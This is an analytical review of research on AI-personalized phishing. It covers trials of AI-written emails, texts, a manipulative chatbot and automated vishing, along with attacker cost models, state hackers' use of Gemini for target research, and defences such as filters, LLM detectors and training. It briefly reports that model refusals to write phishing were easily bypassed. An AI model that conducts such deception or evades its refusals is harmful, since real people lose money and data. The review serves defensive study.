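The trial shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing. It had no human-written emails or younger recipients for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI made the emails more effective or whether older people are easier to deceive. Heiding and Lermen suspect the true risk is higher, because volunteers who receive several messages within a few days may become cautious. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

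### Text messages

The text messages in the pilot study by Francia and colleagues were individually tailored, unlike the emails in the two trials above. GPT-4 and the students used details supplied by the 25 volunteers to write to them about their job, a hobby or a possession they had shown on social media. In the final version, published in August 2026, participants said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', so KSL almost certainly took its figures from this study.

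The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 percentage points in the students' favor to 16.3 in GPT-4's (p = 0.147). The researchers removed about a third of the students' messages as incomplete or otherwise unusable but picked GPT-4's at random, so the selection probably helped the students. But longer messages did better, and GPT-4's lead shrank when the analysis adjusted for length and topic.

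The topic made a clearer difference. Participants said they would click on 38% of the messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about a possession. A person's job, which may be the most useful detail for an attacker, is often easy to find online.

Nobody in this study received a text on a phone. Participants judged printed messages, so the percentages measure intentions.

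### What a conversation adds

If Nadia doubts that the map society exists, she deletes the email and the attempt is over. In a conversation, a model can answer her doubts, build trust over days of harmless talk and delay its request until she is likely to agree. It can also ask her for personal details that reconnaissance didn't find.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, which ran on three open models from Mistral and Meta. The chatbots set up to extract personal information obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. The most effective approach relied on empathy and emotional support, and participants rated it almost as harmless as an ordinary chatbot. None of the chatbots started with a profile of the participant or posed as a person.

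### A week of chat with a model or a person

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. The researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a trained human, and the other was a system based mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o writing summaries of earlier chats. The 22 people who completed the study believed that both were human.

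On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. According to Gressel and colleagues, 46% did so for the model and 18% for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the model than in the human (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Neither partner started with a profile of the participant, so any tailoring came from what participants said during the chats.

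The conversations show how a model can recover when a participant doubts it. When the model forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, the participant accepted a brief excuse. Another participant asked whether their partner was using AI to reply, and believed the model's explanation that it was typing between work projects.

The gap in compliance is less certain than it looks. The percentages fit 10 of the 22 participants installing the model's app and 4 installing the human's. Each participant received both requests, so the statistical significance depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, an exact test for paired answers gives p ≈ 0.03. If only three did, it gives p ≈ 0.07. The two requests were also for different apps, a puzzle app from the human and a productivity app from the model.

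The human partners were people from a university with six hours of training, so the study does not show that a model outperforms professional scammers. The researchers had also told participants to keep chatting, so it is unclear how many would have answered a stranger. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending money.

### Automated phone calls

Vishing is phishing by phone call. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system in which GPT-4 Turbo decides what to say and speech software handles the listening and talking. They paid 240 people, recruited online, to play a secretary at an invented company. Each person took three calls. In one of them, the caller tried to obtain confidential but fictitious information: the chief executive's direct number, a password or a social security number.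 The system knew only the participant's name, so the calls were not individually tailored.

The researchers divided the 240 participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. In total, 124 participants (52%) gave the information away.

| What participants heard beforehand | Gave the information away |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also: do not share confidential information with unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
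| Also: examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also: callers have deceived the company before | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The drop from 77% to 33% is evidence that warnings can matter a great deal. But the participants were playing a role with nothing of their own to lose, and the warnings partly served as instructions for playing it. An employee who heard the same advice in a training session months earlier might not apply it as well.

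Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 did so by putting the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email. These tactics would also work against a human caller.

Longer calls succeeded slightly less often. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a long call gives the target more chances to notice the deception, which would count against the idea that conversation always helps the attacker. Another explanation is that the system hung up once it succeeded, which would make successful calls shorter.

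After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had recognized this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflated that figure. In the WhatsApp study, 20 of the 22 participants identified the AI once they knew there was one, although most had trusted it until then.

The trial had no human callers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the system did better or worse than a person. Speech software has improved since 2024, but a limited search in October 2026 found no later trial that measured how many people comply with automated calls.

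### Simulated victims

Some researchers have one language model play the scammer and another the victim. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 such conversations. Human experts reviewed how the conversations ended.

Such simulations are useful for comparing tactics and for checking whether a model will play a scammer, but they predict little about whether real people will click. About half of the employees in the trial by Bethany and colleagues never opened their email, whereas a simulated victim reads and answers every message. Some employees who entered data said they had been busy or stressed, and others had talked to their supervisor about professional development earlier that day. A simulated victim has no workday to influence its response, and its suspicion depends on its training and instructions, so its success rate against scams partly reflects the researchers'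 choices.

The large number of simulated conversations gives a more precise estimate of how one model behaves towards another, but not of how people behave. One way to test whether simulated victims can stand in for people would be to show them the six emails from the university trial and check whether they rank the emails as the employees did.

### Who has been studied

| Trial | Participants | Individually tailored? | What researchers measured |
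|---|---|---|---|
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 university employees | No | Clicks and data entered |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | No, name at most | Clicks |
| Francia and colleagues | 25 volunteers, 15 with ties to a university | Yes, from details they supplied | Intention to click |
| Zhan and colleagues | 502 people recruited online | Only during the chat | Personal details disclosed |
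| Gressel and colleagues | 22 volunteers, mostly from a university | Only during the chat | Trust and installing an app |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 paid role-players | No, name only | Fictitious information disclosed |

None of these trials had a model research a person online and then hold a conversation with them, though that combination might help an attacker most.

Most participants in these trials were university members or volunteers, as in the two main email trials. Many were also comfortable with technology. Some of the older volunteers belonged to a computer club, and 95% of the role-players rated themselves as at least competent with technology. The chat and phone trials required participants to speak English. Weinz and colleagues tested employees at three organizations, but their AI-written emails were not personalized.

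That leaves out most people outside universities, including shop workers, unemployed people and older people who are not online enough to join a computer club. It also leaves out many of the people criminals prefer. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed look for people who are lonely and eager for connection, but for ethical reasons the researchers screened their own volunteers for severe distress before letting them take part.

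## What automation costs an attacker, and what attackers are recorded doing

Automation has cut the cost of researching Nadia Brandt and writing her an email to a few cents. It is harder to establish whether attackers have responded by emailing more people like her.

### What each message costs

Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the research and writing. Czybik and colleagues ran their small open models on one graphics card for about 50 hours to produce 4,010 emails, or 45 seconds each. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $100. Web searches cost another $20, for a total of about $120, or three cents per email. Their introduction instead gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails.

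The researcher in Braunschweig took seven minutes per email but drew more clicks, so the cost per click is a fairer comparison than the cost per email. The table values the researcher's time at two hourly wages from Heiding and colleagues' economic analysis, the US average of $34.55 and a global average of $2.25.

| Who wrote the emails | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
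| Small open models | $0.03 | 10.4% | $0.29 |
| Researcher at the global average wage | $0.26 | 24.2% | $1.08 |
| Researcher at the US average wage | $4.03 | 24.2% | $17 |

These figures leave out the cost of building the system and of sending the emails, which went out through the university's training platform. Personalization is also worth paying for only if it gets enough extra clicks over a generic email, which costs almost nothing per recipient. In Braunschweig, personalization added about 45 clicks per 1,000 emails for about $30, or about 67 cents per extra click.

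More thorough research costs more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chen and colleagues' search agent cost just under $3 per person, roughly 75 times what Heiding and colleagues spent on a whole email.

### The profit model, term by term

Heiding and colleagues estimate what an attacker earns per hour from each kind of email in their trial. Their formula amounts to

profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) / t − w.

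| Term | Meaning | Value for automated emails | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | Payoff from one successful attack | $136 | Security companies' estimates |
| p | Click rate | 53.8% | The 101-person trial |
| q | Conversion rate, the share of clicks that bring in money | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% | Marketing statistics |
| C | Fixed cost per email | $0.05 | Four cents for the language models, one for the sending domain |
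| t | Attacker's time per email | 1 minute | Assumption |
| w | Hourly wage the attacker gives up | $34.55 or $2.25 | Average US and global wages |

The paper's cost formula has a minus sign in front of C, but its results correctly add the fixed cost to the cost of time.

At the middle conversion rate, an automated email brings in $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72, which leaves $1.67 after subtracting the five cents. At 60 emails an hour, the attacker makes about $100, or about $66 after subtracting the US wage of $34.55. Heiding and colleagues report $65.70. Their other results at this conversion rate follow.

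| Email | Time per email | Profit per hour, US wage | Profit per hour, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 15 min | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human expert | 30 min | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
| Automated | 1 min | $65.70 | $98.00 |
| Human in the loop | 4 min 24 s | $7.40 | $39.70 |

The profit reported in the human-in-the-loop row doesn't match the time reported per email. At 4 minutes 24 seconds per email, an attacker would send about 14 emails an hour and lose about $11 an hour at US wages. The reported profit of $7.40 corresponds to about 24 emails an hour. Heiding and colleagues may have calculated an hourly rate for each email and averaged the rates, which gives quick emails more weight. Full automation is more profitable either way, because human checking raised the click rate by only two percentage points.

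The first two rows understate the efficiency of human attackers. Heiding and colleagues count 30 minutes for every expert email, but the experts wrote one text for their whole group. Spread over 24 recipients, half an hour is 75 seconds each, and at that pace the expert email would earn about $48 an hour at US wages. With 50 recipients and the same click rate, it would earn more than the automated emails. Heiding and colleagues reasonably doubt that a single text would work on a larger and more varied group. But their comparison combines the time needed to tailor each email by hand with the click rate of an email that the experts did not tailor individually.

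The same problem affects the control email, which loses money because the calculation includes 15 minutes for each copy. Generic phishing makes money because the attacker writes the text only once.

### Lower click rates

The volunteers clicked far more often than the staff in Braunschweig. At a click rate of 10%, an automated email brings in 32 cents, or 27 cents after the fixed cost. Sixty emails an hour earn about $16, so the attacker loses about $18 an hour at US wages and gains about $14 at the global average wage.

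Setting the profit to zero gives the lowest click rate at which the attacker breaks even.

| Conversion rate | Click rate needed, US wage | Click rate needed, global wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 77% | 10.7% |
| 2.35% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 7.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The volunteers' 54% is high enough in every case except the one that combines the low conversion rate with US wages. The 10.4% in Braunschweig is high enough in three of the six cases and slightly too low in a fourth.

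Verizon's median click rate for simulated phishing emails is much lower, at 1.4%. The median for simulated voice calls and text messages is 2%, according to Keepnet (2026), a security company that supplied some of the data. At a 1.4% click rate and the middle conversion rate, an email brings in 4.5 cents and costs five, so the attacker loses money even if labor is free. Tailored emails would probably draw more clicks, though.

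### How many recipients pay for the tool

An attacker also has to build the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours and costs $16,120 at $62 an hour, the average pay of a machine learning engineer. At the global wage and the middle conversion rate, the attacker earns $1.63 per email after all other costs and needs to send 9,878 emails to recover that sum. It takes 2,832 emails at the high conversion rate and 45,860 at the low one.

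These numbers depend on the volunteers' click rate. At a 10% click rate, the attacker would need about 69,000 recipients to break even at the middle conversion rate and 16,000 at the high one, and would never break even at the low one. A criminal group that reuses the tool can spread the recipients over many campaigns, so even 69,000 may not be a serious obstacle.

The cost of the tool is also uncertain. Heiding and colleagues write that doubling it would increase the break-even number "only modestly", but the break-even number would double too. They also assume a US engineer's pay for building the tool but the global average wage for running it. If the builder also earned $2.25 an hour, the tool would cost $585 and the attacker would break even at about 360 recipients. Coding assistants have improved a lot since 2024, so building the tool probably takes fewer than 260 hours now.

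They also state that AI phishing becomes more profitable than expert phishing for groups of around 5,000 people, regardless of the conversion rate, but their own figures don't support this. At the global wage, automation is worth about $1 more per email than the experts' method, so recovering $16,120 takes roughly 15,500 to 16,000 recipients. With only 5,000, the experts' method is more profitable at all three conversion rates.

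### Which assumptions matter most

The conversion rate is the least certain term. Heiding and colleagues had no credible figure for phishing, so they used the share of visitors to commercial websites who do what the site wants. The median across industries was 2.35%, with real estate lowest and food and beverages highest. They note that the rate for phishing could be higher, because people who fall for the first step may also fall for the next, or lower, because some notice the deception after clicking.

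In the university trial of lateral phishing by Bethany and colleagues, about 44% of the people who clicked on GPT-4's emails then entered login details. If the same share of victims did so here, a conversion rate of 2.35% would mean that about one in 19 stolen logins brings in money. That seems possible, but the trial does not show what a stolen login is worth.

The $136 payoff could also be off by a factor of several. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI, with losses of $215 million, or about $1,120 per complaint. At that payoff, the $18 hourly loss at a 10% click rate becomes a gain of about $120. But the average covers only people who filed a complaint, and a few large losses can raise it a lot. It also measures what victims lost, which can be more than criminals kept.

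Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, involves much larger sums. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of over $3 billion, an average of more than $120,000 per complaint. At that payoff, one success in about 38,000 clicks would bring in as much per click as one in 43 does in the profit model. That helps explain why attackers might still choose staff who can approve payments over an archivist in Ellerby.

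Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they note probably makes their profit estimates too high. In the $66 example, the attacker succeeds about 0.76 times per hour of emailing. If each success takes another two and a half hours of work, such as logging in to accounts and moving the money, the profit at US wages disappears.

The assumed minute of human time per email has the opposite effect. Heiding and colleagues describe the fully automated process as needing no human time, yet at US wages the minute costs 58 cents, more than ten times the fixed cost. At a 10% click rate, an attacker who spent less than 28 seconds per email would make a profit. The $18 loss therefore depends on the assumed minute, which nobody measured.

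The calculation also assumes that a person's chance of clicking is unrelated to how much money they have, and that defenders do nothing new. If tailored phishing became common, people might grow warier and employers might filter more strictly. Heiding and colleagues say in a footnote that the large profits may last only until defenders adapt.

They report that automation raises profitability by up to 50 times. At the global wage, the automated method earns about 36 times as much per hour as the experts at the high conversion rate and about 80 times as much at the middle one. These ratios are unstable because the experts' profits are close to zero, so the finding that automation is more profitable is more useful than the size of the gain. Automated spear-phishing is probably profitable when wages are low and the click rate is at least a few percent. If the attack needs almost no human labor,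 wages don't have to be low.

### Reconnaissance by state-backed groups

Heiding and colleagues exclude espionage from the profit model because its gains are political and hard to value in money. But the best-documented cases of attackers using language models to research targets come from state-backed groups, for whom researching targets individually was already worthwhile.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how hacking groups used Gemini, Google's language model, in the last quarter of 2025. It gives four cases that involve choosing or researching targets.

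| Group | Country | What the group used Gemini for | What Google saw next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temp.HEX | China | Compiling detailed information on specific individuals, including some in Pakistan | No attack directly from this research, but similar targets in a later campaign |
| UNC6418 | Not attributed | Looking for email addresses and account credentials | A phishing campaign against all of these accounts, focused on Ukraine and the defense sector |
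| APT42 | Iran | Finding official email addresses, devising a persona from a target's biography, translating | Not reported |
| UNC2970 | North Korea | Profiling high-value targets, including job roles and salaries at defense and security companies | Not reported |

Temp.HEX's research most resembles the profiles that Chen and colleagues' agent produced. APT42 already had the target's biography and used Gemini to develop a pretext. UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, mostly looked up companies and positions. UNC6418's research has the clearest link to an attack, but the group was looking for email addresses, and Google does not report whether the emails that followed were personalized.

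The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that attackers asked models to map the staff hierarchies of large companies, particularly in their finance, security and human resources departments. One attacker tried to learn the make and model of a high-value target's computer and asked for photos of the person using it.

Other uses concern only the text of the message. Google notes that attackers use models to write in the tone of a target organization or in a language the attackers don't speak well, which improves generic phishing as much as spear-phishing. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's September report in which a China-linked espionage group used Claude, Gemini or Codex to write spear-phishing lures, exploit scripts and bug fixes. It is unclear from the article whether the group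 also used the models to research the recipients.

So far, these cases show that groups already doing spear-phishing are saving time on it. In February, Google reported no "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed groups. It also wrote that criminals were interested in using agents to automate spear-phishing, but that it had seen no evidence of such agents in real attacks.

Google's evidence is partial, drawn from what people type into Gemini and what its subsidiary Mandiant finds when investigating break-ins. An attacker who runs open models on private hardware, as Czybik and colleagues assumed, has no account for a developer to detect or close. The reports also omit how many recipients clicked.

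### Criminal automation without a lure

The clearest case in Google's September report of a criminal using agents did not involve a phishing lure. According to Help Net Security, an attacker who was probably after money took over an organization's cloud servers and set up several agents there. In less than six hours, the agents built and ran a campaign that scanned other systems for vulnerabilities and collected thousands of login credentials. Google said it had "not yet observed" attacks that were fully autonomous from start to finish.

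On November 16, Google reported finding a system that discovered and exploited vulnerabilities with no human involvement in those stages, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. The same report covers a suspected North Korean group that approached cryptocurrency firms through fake recruiter profiles with AI-generated pictures. AI helped create the fake senders, but the summary does not mention automated research on the recipients.

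Attackers may automate attacks on software vulnerabilities because a program can check immediately whether an exploit worked, without waiting for someone to open an email. Consistent with this, Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) reports that about 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which overtook stolen credentials as the most common starting point for the first time in the report's 19 years.

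Cost may also limit some criminal uses of AI. Google says the price of premium models and computing power is one of the main barriers for attackers, and Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes how some attackers steal AI accounts or cloud computing to avoid paying. Phishing costs three to five cents per email, so this barrier affects it much less than it affects long-running agents that search for vulnerabilities.

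### What complaints and breach counts can show

Phishing complaints fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to about 193,000 in 2024 and were almost unchanged at 191,561 in 2025, according to CU Times. They might have risen if attackers were already widely sending cheaply tailored messages to ordinary people.

This is weak evidence against a shift, because a victim may never connect a stolen password with an email opened weeks earlier. Someone who lost money through a tailored email may also report it as investment fraud or business email compromise. The FBI's list of the ten costliest crime types in 2025 includes business email compromise but not phishing. Attackers who sent fewer but more convincing messages could also do more harm while generating fewer complaints.

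The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, equal to about 5% of the $17.7 billion Americans lost to cyber-enabled fraud. Investment scams accounted for about 70% of the AI-related losses, or $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

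These complaints mention AI in some way, and the FBI says the count may be too low. Victims who notice a fake video can report it, but few could tell that a language model wrote an email. In the text-message study by Francia and colleagues, participants correctly guessed about half the time whether AI or a student had written a message. The category covers audio and video deepfakes as well as phishing emails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

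Verizon's data show no clear rise in attacks on people either. NINJIO's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigation Report* (2026) reports human involvement in 62% of confirmed breaches, near the bottom of the 60–74% range in the last four reports. The number of attacks could still grow while that share stays stable, and the "human involvement" category doesn't record whether a message was tailored or who wrote it.

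### Vendors' figures on volume and AI

Companies that sell email security report much steeper growth. One of them, Cofense, says it caught one phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with one every 42 seconds in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That is an increase from about 750,000 emails to about 1.7 million. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by about 1% over the same period. Cofense counts what its own service detects, so its total would also rise if it gained customers or improved its detection, and the coverage does not adjust for either.

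Cofense attributes the growth to AI but gives no measured share of AI-written emails. It reports that 76% of the web addresses in the first step of an infection were unique and cites this as a sign of AI-driven variation. But Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* adds that 94% of those addresses reused infrastructure Cofense had seen before, and simple scripts can also generate unique addresses.

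In Infosecurity Magazine's summary, some of Cofense's evidence for "highly personalized campaigns" is phishing sites that deliver different files depending on the visitor's device. This has little to do with the recipient's life, since everyone with the same phone might see the same page. Cofense also says that lures often draw on job roles and social media, which is reconnaissance in the usual sense, but the coverage gives no count of these lures.

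IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that 22% of UK organizations experienced AI-generated attacks, compared with more than a quarter worldwide. The headline refers to breaches, but the text gives the share of organizations reporting such attacks. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* gives the sample as 602 breached organizations in 16 countries and regions. If they were spread evenly, the UK's 22% would be about eight organizations. Because the sample contains only breached organizations, it cannot show how common such attacks are among others.

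Czybik and colleagues' introduction cites another widely repeated kind of statistic, the security company Barracuda Networks' report that spear-phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of breaches. Verizon found human involvement of any kind in only 62% of breaches. The samples differ, but the two figures cannot both describe breaches in general.

Software that detects AI-written text could estimate the share of phishing emails written by AI without relying on victims' guesses, but its errors would distort the result. Suppose 10% of phishing emails are AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 18% of all phishing emails, nearly double the true share. Even an accurate count would not show how many emails were tailored to their targets. It would include a parcel notice that a model had translated but miss an email about Nadia's talk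 that a person had researched and written.

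## How well filters, models and training stop personalized phishing

A phishing email tailored to Nadia Brandt can fail because the model refuses to write it, a filter blocks it, or Nadia recognizes it as phishing. If she clicks, her employer's systems may still limit the damage.

### Refusals and account monitoring

Heiding and colleagues found that most models' refusals to write phishing emails were easy to avoid, and that no model refused their reconnaissance requests. They explain that a good phishing email can differ from a legitimate one only in its sender's purpose, which the text doesn't reveal. If a real map society wrote to Nadia about her talk, its email could match the attacker's word for word. A model that refused to write such emails would also refuse recruiters, charities and conference organizers. Refusing reconnaissance requests would cause the same problem, since people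 routinely look each other up before interviews and meetings.

A provider can also monitor an account's activity over time. One request for an invitation looks harmless, but an account that submits a thousand personal profiles and asks for an email to each person stands out. A marketing company's account might look similar, though. Google's threat reports of February and May 2026 suggest that a provider can recognize some attackers this way, but they don't show how many it misses. Providers can't monitor open models that attackers run on their own hardware.

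### What ordinary filters catch

Mail servers usually start by checking where a message came from. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a server verify that the domain in the sender's address authorized the message. They make it hard to forge an address at the real map society's domain, but an attacker who registers a similar domain can pass all three checks. Liu and colleagues found that only 10% of the messages in PhishPot, a public collection of phishing emails, forged the sender's address.

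Content filters then examine the message itself. In Braunschweig, the university's commercial filter flagged 1 of 3,949 test emails. At another university, Liu and colleagues found that the filter caught 3 of 87 simulated spear-phishing emails. In the volunteer trial, filters blocked none of the AI-written emails. Liu and colleagues also found that the rules that fired most often in two widely used filters, SpamAssassin and RSpamd, mostly concerned a message's formatting and transport. A well-formed email with plausible text triggers few such rules.

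Filters work better once a campaign is under way. Czybik and colleagues note that their campaign reused a set of sender names, so a filtering rule based on those names would have been reliable. But someone has to notice the campaign first, and participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues were less likely to report the most detailed emails.

### Language models as filters

In the third quarter of 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested whether language models could recognize phishing. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails, 363 of them phishing, and asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counted as a detection.

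| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sent in the trial | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on the writing model |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing from archives and an inbox | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails, and all ten it missed were ordinary phishing. GPT-4o flagged about 26% overall. A different threshold would not have helped GPT-4o much, because its average score was 32 for the AI-written emails from the trial and 22 for the legitimate ones. Claude's averages were 83 and 15, respectively.

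In a smaller test with 20 emails, models caught more phishing when the researchers asked how suspicious an email was than when they asked about its intention. When asked about suspicion, Claude raised no false alarms, but a model from Mistral flagged many legitimate emails.

The 97.25% figure probably overstates how well Claude would detect phishing from varied attackers. The researchers' own tool wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails from the same set of instructions, so most of the test measured how well Claude recognized one style. Claude also often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so emails from a more convincing address might have seemed less suspicious.

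### Why 18 legitimate emails are too few

Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate messages. If its true false-alarm rate were 15%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.85¹⁸) of classifying all 18 correctly, so the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 15%.

The exact false-positive rate matters a lot because most emails are legitimate. Suppose Nadia receives 1,000 emails and 10 are phishing, in line with the rough 1% estimate that Heiding and colleagues cite. A filter as sensitive as Claude would catch 9.7 of the 10 on average.

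| False-alarm rate | Phishing emails flagged | Legitimate emails flagged | Share of flagged emails that are phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.7 | 149 | 6% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9.7 | 1.0 | 91% |

At 15%, Nadia would have to search the flagged emails for 149 genuine ones, and she would probably soon stop using the filter. The result for the 18 emails is compatible with all three rates, so the test does not show whether Claude would be useful in a real inbox.

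### PiMRef: checking who the sender claims to be

Liu and colleagues' detector, PiMRef, uses three steps to compare an email sender's claimed identity with known facts, rather than judging whether the email sounds suspicious.

1. A small language model finds the words in the sender's name, subject and text that state who the sender is, such as the name of a museum.
2. PiMRef looks up that organization's official email domains in a database. The matching tolerates misspelled names. If the email claims to come from inside the recipient's own organization, for example by opening with "Dear colleague", PiMRef compares the sender's domain with the recipient's instead.
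3. The same small model looks for a request to act, such as following a link or replying.

PiMRef raises an alert if the sender's domain doesn't match the claimed identity and the email includes a call to action. If Nadia received an invitation to speak at a well-known museum, sent from a domain the museum doesn't use, the alert could show her the mismatch.

Liu and colleagues built the database with a search agent, which found 4,536 email domains for 3,650 organizations. In a check of 100 organizations, 97% of the domains the agent returned were correct, and it found 93% of all the correct domains.

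They then compared PiMRef with other detectors on the 14,672 AI-written emails in their SpearMail collection and on 2,103 legitimate emails.

| Detector | SpearMail emails caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin (rules) | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| RSpamd (rules) | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| ChatSpamDetector (GPT-4) | 76% | 9.9% |
| HelpHed, stacking version (trained classifier) | 96% | 14.6% |
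| PiMRef | 86% | 1.2% |

HelpHed caught more phishing than PiMRef but flagged about 12 times as many legitimate emails. The paper's abstract gives PiMRef's false-alarm rate as 0.81%, but the full results list 1.19% for PiMRef and 0.81% for SpamAssassin. On a larger set of 90,155 legitimate emails, PiMRef flagged 250 (0.28%). Many were newsletters that organizations had sent through outside mailing services. Ten senders accounted for 216 of the 250 false alarms, so a short list of exceptions would remove most of them.

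The 86% applies only to emails that impersonate real organizations, since SpearMail contains no others. On another benchmark, Liu and colleagues scored only the 2,529 of 8,308 emails that imitated real organizations. The invented map society in Nadia's case has its own domain and no official address to contradict it, so these results don't show how PiMRef would handle that lure. PiMRef also can't detect a message from a colleague's hijacked account, because the address is genuine. It also depends on the email making a clear claim about its sender.

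### The same detectors in real inboxes

Liu and colleagues also ran the detectors on the 9,369 emails in three volunteers' inboxes. Only six were known to be real phishing emails, so the researchers had sent the volunteers 87 simulated ones. Of the emails PiMRef flagged, 90.29% were phishing, compared with 6.85% of those ChatSpamDetector flagged.

The 90.29% is consistent with 103 flagged emails, of which 93 were phishing and 10 were false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. ChatSpamDetector's figure implies nearly 1,200 false alarms, or about 13% of the legitimate emails. These rates are close to the bottom and top rows, respectively, of the base-rate table above.

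The simulated emails made both detectors look better than they would in normal use. Without them, PiMRef would have flagged six phishing emails and 10 legitimate ones, so 38% of its alerts would have been correct, compared with about 0.5% for ChatSpamDetector. The volunteers gave feedback only on emails that at least one detector had flagged, so the count of six leaves out any phishing that every detector missed.

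### What screening costs

Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much money victims would otherwise lose. Screening 1,000 emails with Claude Opus would prevent about $17 in losses at the volunteers' click rate but only about $3 at the Braunschweig staff's, assuming that 1% of emails are phishing, that Claude Opus detects the same share of them as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and that the payoff and middle conversion rate from the study's profit model apply.

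Their own break-even figures look more favorable, apparently because they leave out the click rate and so treat every recipient as clicking. But replacing the profit model's $136 with the FBI's average of about $1,120 per phishing complaint raises the $3 to about $27. PiMRef takes about 0.05 seconds per email and needs no commercial model for routine checks, so an employer could run it on everything and use a more expensive model only for doubtful cases, though nobody has tested that combination.

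### Does training help?

Many employers require annual security training and send simulated phishing emails that lead anyone who clicks to a page of advice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed both at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organization. Over eight months in 2023, the organization sent one simulated email a month to 19,789 employees, whom it had randomly assigned to five groups. After clicking, four groups saw different kinds of training page, and the control group saw only an error message.

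The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group on average. After adjusting for the lure and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimate that training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863–0.950). The time since someone had completed the annual training made no significant difference.

The choice of lure mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Training barely changed the click rate on the vacation lure, which was 31.0% in the control group and ranged from 29.9% to 32.0% across the trained groups. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

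Part of the reason is that few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, and they closed it immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the kind of page. They completed 24% of the sessions.

People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than people who were given one but didn't finish it. The lesson may not have caused this gap, since more careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues argue that the lesson probably did help, because people who finished a static page of advice showed no such improvement.

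### Why the training studies disagree

Other large studies have found effects ranging from harm to clear benefit. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) followed 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. According to Ho and colleagues, it found that trained employees clicked more often than a randomly chosen control group. A smaller study by the same team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked equally well. Most of the effect may therefore come from reminding employees that phishing exists.

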